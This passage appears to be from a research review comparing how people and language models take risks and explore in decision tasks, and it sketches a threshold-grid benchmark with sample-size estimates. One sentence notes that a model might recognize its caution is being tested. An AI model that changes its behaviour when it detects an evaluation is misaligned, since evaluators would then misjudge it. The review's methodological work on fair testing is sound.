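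In another task, players saw ten boxes in two colours and bet on which colour hid a coin. People bet about a quarter of their points when the split was six to four, and more as the odds improved. Two models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90% whatever the odds and earned the highest scores.

Whether such large bets are wise depends on the goal. Suppose a correct bet wins the amount staked and a wrong one loses it. With a 60% chance of being right, a bet gains 20% of the stake on average, so someone who wants the highest average should stake everything. But if points carry over for many rounds, they grow fastest when the share staked, f, maximizes

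0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which gives f = 0.2. With a 90% chance, the best share is 0.8. By that standard, people were right to bet little at first and raise their bets as the odds improved.

An agent can also score well without checking alternatives. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play 200 runs of 100 picks in each condition. When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models earned 73 or 74 rewards per run in some settings, close to the average of 75 from always picking the better option. But at their least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched options after only 1% or 2% of unrewarded picks.

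When both options paid off equally often, DeepSeek divided its picks evenly on average in one setting, much as people do. But the standard deviation between its runs was 0.45, compared with 0.18 for people and close to the 0.5 expected if each run used only one option. Wang and colleagues took their human figures from an earlier study. They limited the models to one-character answers, so the results don't show how a model would choose if it could reason first.

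### Gathering evidence and using it

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured the skill of collecting evidence separately from the skill of drawing conclusions from it. Players had four buttons. One showed red 90% of the time, and the others showed red half the time. In each round, up to three buttons were unavailable. After 2 to 15 presses, players had to name the unusual button.

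The 46 people who finished all 100 games named the right button about 61% of the time. Guessing would succeed in 25% of games and the best possible strategy in 67.8%. The best models did about as well as people.

To find out where a player lost points, the researchers kept the player's button presses but replaced the final answer with the best conclusion from the evidence those presses produced. Suppose a player is right in 55% of games and would have been right in 62% with the best conclusions. That player loses 7 percentage points by misusing evidence and another 5.8 by collecting the wrong evidence.

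Several models matched or beat people at using evidence, but every model lost more than people did through poor choices of which button to press. This difference was statistically significant in all but one condition. Letting models reason for longer reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. An agent that succeeds as often as people overall may therefore still explore less well. No button press in this task could do harm, so the result applies to exploration but not to caution.

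### Risk attitudes in four settings

An agent may act boldly because it sees little danger or because it readily accepts danger. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by collecting a danger rating from 0 to 100 with each decision. The study tested 100 people and six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2. Participants steered a drone through hidden wind, judged how urgently simulated patients needed care, and divided money among three assets.

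The researchers placed decisions on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive and estimated each player's average decision across all levels of perceived danger. Two investors who both rate a market at 70 can get different scores if one puts more money into the riskiest asset.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most cautious, to GPT-5.2, the most aggressive. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive of all six in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' scores fell within a narrow band, while people ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive.

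The narrow band is weaker evidence than it looks. Six values usually cover a smaller range than 100 values from the same distribution (on average, about 2.5 versus 5.0 standard deviations if the distribution is normal). Each model also completed 100 trials per task, whereas people had at most 15 minutes. If people completed fewer trials, chance would have spread their scores further apart.

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when risk rises. Six models played poker against copies of themselves with 1,000 chips each, while the researchers raised the larger compulsory bet in three steps from 10 chips to 200. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the share of hands it entered by about 4.8 percentage points per step. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising the stakes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

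No people played, so the results don't show whether human players would have adapted more. Entering fewer hands also isn't always safer, because a player who folds still has to pay the compulsory bets. Someone with few chips left may therefore need to gamble, like the forager with one point of energy.

### Predators, balloons and reserves

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the human experiments on danger. Players chose among nine locations. Locations further forward offered larger rewards but carried a higher chance of a predator attack. Players knew the rewards but had to learn the chance of attack from experience. If attacked, they lost a fixed number of points and the next trial began.

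The researchers compared 100 runs of Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, with 764 people from an earlier experiment. They also gave the model short descriptions of a risk-averse or risk-seeking personality. The table shows the last 60 of 120 trials that each player completed alone.

| Player | Average location (1–9) | Trials ending in capture | Reward per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 32.7% | 11.40 |
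| Llama 3.3, no personality | 4.26 | 23.8% | 11.62 |
| Llama 3.3, risk-averse | 3.11 | 14.5% | 7.70 |
| Llama 3.3, neutral | 4.45 | 26.6% | 12.09 |
| Llama 3.3, risk-seeking | 7.18 | 58.1% | 14.68 |

When the prompt gave it no personality, the model earned about as much as people did and was captured less often. It also adjusted to danger about as much, staying 1.5 steps further back from the more dangerous predator, compared with 1.4 for people. But a few sentences in the prompt changed its capture rate from 15% to 58%, so any comparison between the model and people applies only to the prompt used.

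The risk-seeking version earned the most because a capture deducted points but never ended the game. The task therefore rewards risk-taking that would be disastrous if the first capture were final.

Balloon tasks for language models also differ from the human version. *CogBench* (2024) describes 30 balloons in words and lists the results of earlier ones. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues had four small models state a single number of pumps or cards, so the models couldn't react to each safe pump as a person can.

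The researchers' main result is a reason to watch what agents do instead of asking them. They altered the models' internal activity using descriptions of risk-taking or broader personality traits. This clearly changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but it didn't clearly change their choices in any of 40 tests.

*mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turns 25 psychological tasks, including the balloon task, into environments where an agent's own choices determine what happens next. Many earlier comparisons showed a model the record of a person's game and asked it to predict the next choice. That method can miss errors that build up, because each prediction starts from the person's earlier choices rather than the model's. For example, a model that would have burst the first five balloons never has to deal with the consequences.

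An agent playing its own game may reach situations that no participant encountered. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on human choices in each task and used it to estimate how likely a person would be to do what the agent did. Giving agents a memory raised their scores, mainly because it made their choices more predictable rather than more human-like. The network's estimates are least certain when the agent behaves most unusually.

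*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models far behind current ones, could guard a reserve. In one task, the agent had to keep a quantity near a target while it fell by an average of one unit per step. The agent earned 1 point for each unit it added but lost 110 points for being 11 units above the target. Other tasks involved two such quantities or a renewable resource.

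Each model played each task ten times for 100 steps. The models often acted sensibly for tens of steps and then failed, for instance because they kept increasing one quantity even as the penalties grew. There was no human group, and running out never ended the game, unlike in Korn and Bach's foraging experiments.

No published study seems to have given the threshold task to both people and language models. The closest studies each leave out the loss that ends the round, the unknown payoffs or the human players.

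### A test built on the threshold task

A suitable test could keep the 121-square grid, the revealed starting square and the threshold of 50 from the human experiment. People and agents would get the same instructions, practice rounds and list of earlier picks with their payoffs. The program would reject invalid choices from either group without ending the round.

The payoffs should come from newly generated functions that have never appeared online. People and agents would play the same grids, so that neither side gets easier ones. No person would see a grid twice, and the agent would start each round without any memory of the grid.

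Some rounds would last 10 picks and others 40, because players have little reason to enlarge the safe set in short rounds. A payoff below 50 would end the round in one version, deduct 20 points in another and have no further effect in a third. The threshold would stay at 50 in all three, because raising it would also guarantee a better starting square.

The test would report four results:

- Breaches: the share of rounds that a payoff below 50 ends. The researchers should also record the estimated danger of every pick, since a sensible pick can turn out badly.
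- Reward: the average total per round, with nothing for picks lost after a breach.
- Newly discovered safe options: the number of squares that count as safe at the end but not at the start. One Gaussian process, with the same settings for everyone, would make this judgment.
- Response to changed risk: how much the average chance of a payoff below 50 changes between the three versions.

The last result can be used to tell whether an agent is being cautious or acting out of habit. An agent that never leaves the starting square has no breaches, but it also stays there when a low payoff does no special harm.

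Combining the results into one score would hide this timidity. Suppose the starting square always yields 60. One player stays there. A gambler ends 10% of rounds on the second pick, after scoring 60, and otherwise averages 66 per pick. A careful explorer never breaches, averages 60 per pick over the first ten picks while testing the edge of the safe set, and by then has found a square that yields 80. Over ten picks, all three players average a total of 600.

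| Player | Breaches | New safe squares in 10 picks | Total for 10 picks | Total for 40 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 0% | 0 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Gambler | 10% | 8 | 600 | 2,382 |
| Careful explorer | 0% | 15 | 600 | 3,000 |

All three earn 600 points in a short round. Subtracting a penalty for breaches would lower the gambler's score but leave the other two tied. A developer who trained an agent on that score could end up with one that never explores, and would discover the problem only when the agent was given a longer task.

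### How many rounds are enough

Suppose people breach the threshold in 10% of rounds and an agent does so in 5%. A study that should detect this difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95)/0.05² ≈ 430

independent rounds in each group. The second human threshold experiment had only 310 risky rounds in all, which would be too few.

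Rounds by the same person aren't fully independent, because some people are consistently more careful than others. If each person plays ten rounds and the correlation between a person's rounds is 0.1, the human group needs 1.9 times as many rounds, or about 820 rounds from 82 people. Running one agent for 430 rounds can support conclusions about that agent, but not about agents in general. The researchers should also vary the wording of the prompt, given how much it mattered in Okada and colleagues' experiment.

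A perfect record can be misleading too. After ten rounds without a breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as 26%. Even zero breaches in 300 rounds is compatible with a rate near 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 rounds without a breach.

Breach rates also depend on round length. If the danger per pick stays constant, a player who breaches in 10% of 10-pick rounds will breach in 34% of 40-pick rounds. Human results from short rounds are therefore not a baseline for an agent that works on long tasks.

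### Three yardsticks

Comparing an agent with ordinary people shows whether it acts as its users might expect, but not whether it acts well. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that both people and language models give rare events too little weight when they learn from experience. An agent that matched people in this respect would make the same mistake.

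People also vary widely around the average. In Okada and colleagues' comparison, the predator caught people in 32.7% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. It caught the model in 23.8% of trials on average, which makes the model more cautious than the average person but well within the human range. If people's capture rates followed a normal distribution, about 29% of people would have been caught less often than the model.

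Skilled people with something to lose are a better comparison when deciding whether an agent can take over a job. For an agent that manages databases, these would be database administrators using familiar tools. In the threshold task, they could be people who have practised until their scores stop improving and who would lose a substantial bonus after a breach. Such people are expensive to recruit, so the groups will often be small.

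Sun and colleagues' participants do not meet this standard. They received about five minutes of training for each task, including an introduction to the scale that hospitals use to rank urgent cases. Their results show how people judge simulated patients after a short lesson, not how experienced triage nurses would judge them.

An optimal algorithm shows how much better anyone could do with the same information. It can reveal a weakness that people and agents share, and Guiomar and colleagues used one to separate poor sampling from poor conclusions. But the optimal choice depends on the goal. An algorithm that maximizes average points will accept a breach whenever the expected gain is large enough. For the threshold test, a more useful standard would be the highest reward possible with breaches in at most, say, 1% of rounds.

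Calculating that exactly for 121 squares isn't practical, so researchers would need a good approximation. SafeOpt alone wouldn't be enough, because it ignores how many picks remain. The algorithm must also start without knowing the true length-scale, unless the people and agents know it too.

Suppose that, at similar levels of reward, ordinary people breach in 10% of rounds, an agent in 4%, skilled people in 2% and the algorithm in 0.5%. The agent would be safer than most users on their own but less safe than an expert, and even the expert could improve. Reporting only the comparison with ordinary people would make the agent look ready for work it should not yet do.

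### Making the comparison fair

People usually see a picture, while language models receive text. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) compared models with existing human data, including data from 45 people who chose between two options. The people clicked coloured buttons, while the models read structured text. This difference could matter more on a grid, where a person sees at once which squares are neighbours but a model has to work it out from coordinates. A model that does this badly may pick dangerous squares even if it is not inclined to take risks.

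*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) discusses this distinction between performance on a task and the underlying ability. Researchers could check for it by giving the text version to some people and the picture to models that can read images. If people breach far more often with the text than with the picture, part of any gap between people and models probably comes from the presentation.

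Stakes are harder to match, because a few cents may not make people careful and a promise of money may not affect a model's behavior. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports tests of 23 language models on cognitive tasks with and without a mention of payment. Their average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% in every version. The tests measured accuracy, not risk-taking, but they suggest that telling a model it will be paid does not recreate a person's incentives. A safer approach is to tell both people and models exactly how points and breaches count, and to pay people enough that they care about losing money for a breach.

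Models may also have read about the task. The balloon task has been used since 2002, and a model that remembers the usual version could stop at 64 pumps without learning anything from the balloons. Li and colleagues reworded their tasks and changed the payoffs for this reason. New payoff functions prevent a model from recalling the answers, but it might still recognize that its caution is being tested. The researchers could present the grid differently, for example as the settings of two dials on a machine that shuts down if its output falls too low.

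An AI agent can have a similar average score to people but make different mistakes. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 open-weight models with published human results on 13 kinds of task. In a memory test, the models responded to misleading items somewhat as people do, but raised many more false alarms on ordinary items. A threshold test should likewise record whether breaches follow long jumps into unknown territory or small steps from a square whose reward barely met the threshold.

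*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, offers a model for describing the human group. Under this standard, developers report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. For the threshold task, developers should also report the payment rules, the amount of practice and the full spread of scores. They should describe the agent's prompt, memory and tools too, since any of these can change its behaviour.

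Human results can go out of date when researchers change a test. If a new version lets agents run simulations before each pick, the old human scores are no longer comparable, and researchers need to test a new group of people who have the same tool. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of 258 experiments, is designed to make this easier by supporting both new human studies and repeated tests as models change.
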